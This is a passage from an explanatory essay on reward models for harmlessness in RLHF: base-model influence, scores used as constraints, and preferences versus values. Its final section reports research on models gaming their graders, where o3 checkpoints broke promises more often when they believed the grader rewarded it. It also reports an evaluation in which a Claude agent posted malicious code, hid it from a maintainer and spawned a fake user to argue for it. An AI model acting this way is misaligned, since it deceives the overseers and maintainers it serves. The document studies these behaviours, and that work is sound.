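The amount of data mattered much more than its source. The gap between Gemma and Llama persisted in the smaller runs, and the researchers estimate that overcoming it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Anthropic's harmlessness data has about 42,000 comparisons, less than half that number.

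Training on 100,000 comparisons did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Those based on Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma, still differed from those based on Gemma and Llama. Another team trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between them. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences as well.

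These experiments used general preference data and one-word answers, so they don't show that reward models built on Gemma and Llama would score bomb instructions differently. The controlled runs also updated only a small set of added parameters, which may preserve more of the base model's preferences than full training would. But the experiments do show that two reward models trained on exactly the same human choices can still rank values differently, because their scores partly reflect the text their base models were trained on, which no annotator judged.

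The base model can also influence a chatbot in two ways. It shapes the reward, and if the chatbot starts from the same model, the KL penalty keeps the chatbot's outputs close to that model's. Changing the penalty would affect only the second influence.

### A narrow score as one constraint

One response to these findings is that a harmlessness score doesn't need to represent everything people value, because developers can use it to rule out certain responses and rely on other rewards for the rest. Bai and colleagues wrote that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness, and Dai and colleagues made that constraint explicit by limiting the average harmfulness score of a model's responses.

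Much of the evidence supports this view. Reward models trained on both qualities handled both, and Safe RLHF greatly reduced harmful responses. A reward model's preference for "love" over "freedom" matters little when it has to recognise a request for malware. Christian and colleagues accept that training on preferences deals effectively with tone and harmful content, even though deeper differences remain.

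However, a constraint protects people only if it is accurate on the responses the trained model learns to write. Hard training pushes the model towards responses that are scored wrongly, and the labelled data covers some harms poorly. Combining several scores doesn't help with a quality that none of them measures. The misleading answer about elections is not offensive or dangerous and looks helpful, so it could score well on both harmlessness and helpfulness. Developers would need a separate check on accuracy, with graders who can verify the facts.

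The constraint view also leaves the hardest value judgements outside the score, since someone has to decide how much harm to tolerate for a given amount of help. This is an advantage if developers state the limit openly, because others can then dispute it.

### Preferences as the wrong target

A more basic objection is that people's preferences are not the same as their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. Someone may prefer one response because it is kinder and another because it is fairer, but a comparison records only which response the person chose. The data therefore leaves out concepts such as kindness and fairness, which would help in a new situation.

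They also argue that some values have no common scale. Suppose a person in distress could get a frank answer or a gentle one, and an annotator thinks neither is better. Someone then corrects a small mistake in the frank answer. The annotator agrees that it has improved but still can't say it is better than the gentle one. Giving each answer a single score can't represent these judgements, because if the two original answers had equal scores, the corrected one must score higher than the gentle one. Training with a weak KL penalty could then make the model choose the corrected answer almost every time, even though its score is only slightly higher.

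*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that current methods treat preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often don't express genuine preferences, particularly on complex questions about values, and that researchers should check whether a person's answers are consistent before treating them as preferences. If an annotator would answer differently a week later, the reward model has been fitted to the circumstances in which the question was asked rather than to a lasting preference.

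Disagreement among annotators, such as the three psychiatrists with different standards, fits parts of this argument. But annotators' choices are not arbitrary. If they were, the reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on them could not have done so well on a separate test.

The objection also applies only partly to harm labels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise developers for confusing a judgement about a particular norm with an overall preference. An annotator who records whether Sparrow gave financial advice is making a judgement about a norm, regardless of whether they like the response. The argument is therefore stronger against asking annotators which response is better overall than against asking them to label specific violations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale.

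Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people affected. A general assistant, for example, would follow the standards of a good assistant. This gives a better account of who should decide what counts as harmful. But developers would still have to judge whether particular responses meet the norms, and the score from a model trained to predict those judgements would still be a proxy that the AI system could learn to exploit.

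### Learning to satisfy the grader

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now heads the Alignment Research Center, restated a different worry in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for genuinely helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his further point that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust to what they believe an evaluator wants.

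A model can earn high harmlessness scores by refusing everything, even if it has no notion of a grader, because training makes refusals more common. Over-optimisation experiments give plenty of evidence for this. A model might also form beliefs about what the grader rewards and act on them. It could then behave well during training and badly whenever it thought the grader was absent or wanted something else.

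Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this second behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model that follows its grader acts like one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers prefer. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

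They ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training for capabilities, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version was very honest when it believed that honesty earned reward, so an ordinary test under those conditions would have made it look trustworthy. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests, though by different amounts.

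In another experiment, the researchers examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b whose training had rewarded cheating on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This strongly supports Christiano's concern about reinforcement learning in general, but it is weaker evidence about harmlessness rewards. The o3 training was meant to improve capabilities, and the test versions had none of the safety training that a released model gets. A chatbot trained briefly against a harmlessness score may have less chance to learn about its grader. However, Højmark and colleagues count reward models among the graders that a model can learn to follow, and they expect longer training and greater awareness of tests to make the problem worse.

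Field also describes a case that Christiano took from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. It then hid what it had done from the code's maintainer and created a second agent to pose as a user and argue for accepting the change. The case shows that an agent can deceive people to complete a task, but not which part of its training led to this.

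If models learn to follow their graders, even a perfect score would not be enough, because the score could agree with people's values on every response and the trained model could still aim only for a high score. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) says in summary that better graders and fewer exploitable rewards should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

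Researchers could apply Højmark and colleagues' method to a harmlessness score. They would train a model to maximise the score, teach one copy that graders reward safe answers and another that graders reward compliance, and then ask both for help with a crime. If the second copy complied much more often, the model would have learned to do whatever it believes graders reward, however well the score matched people's judgements of harm.
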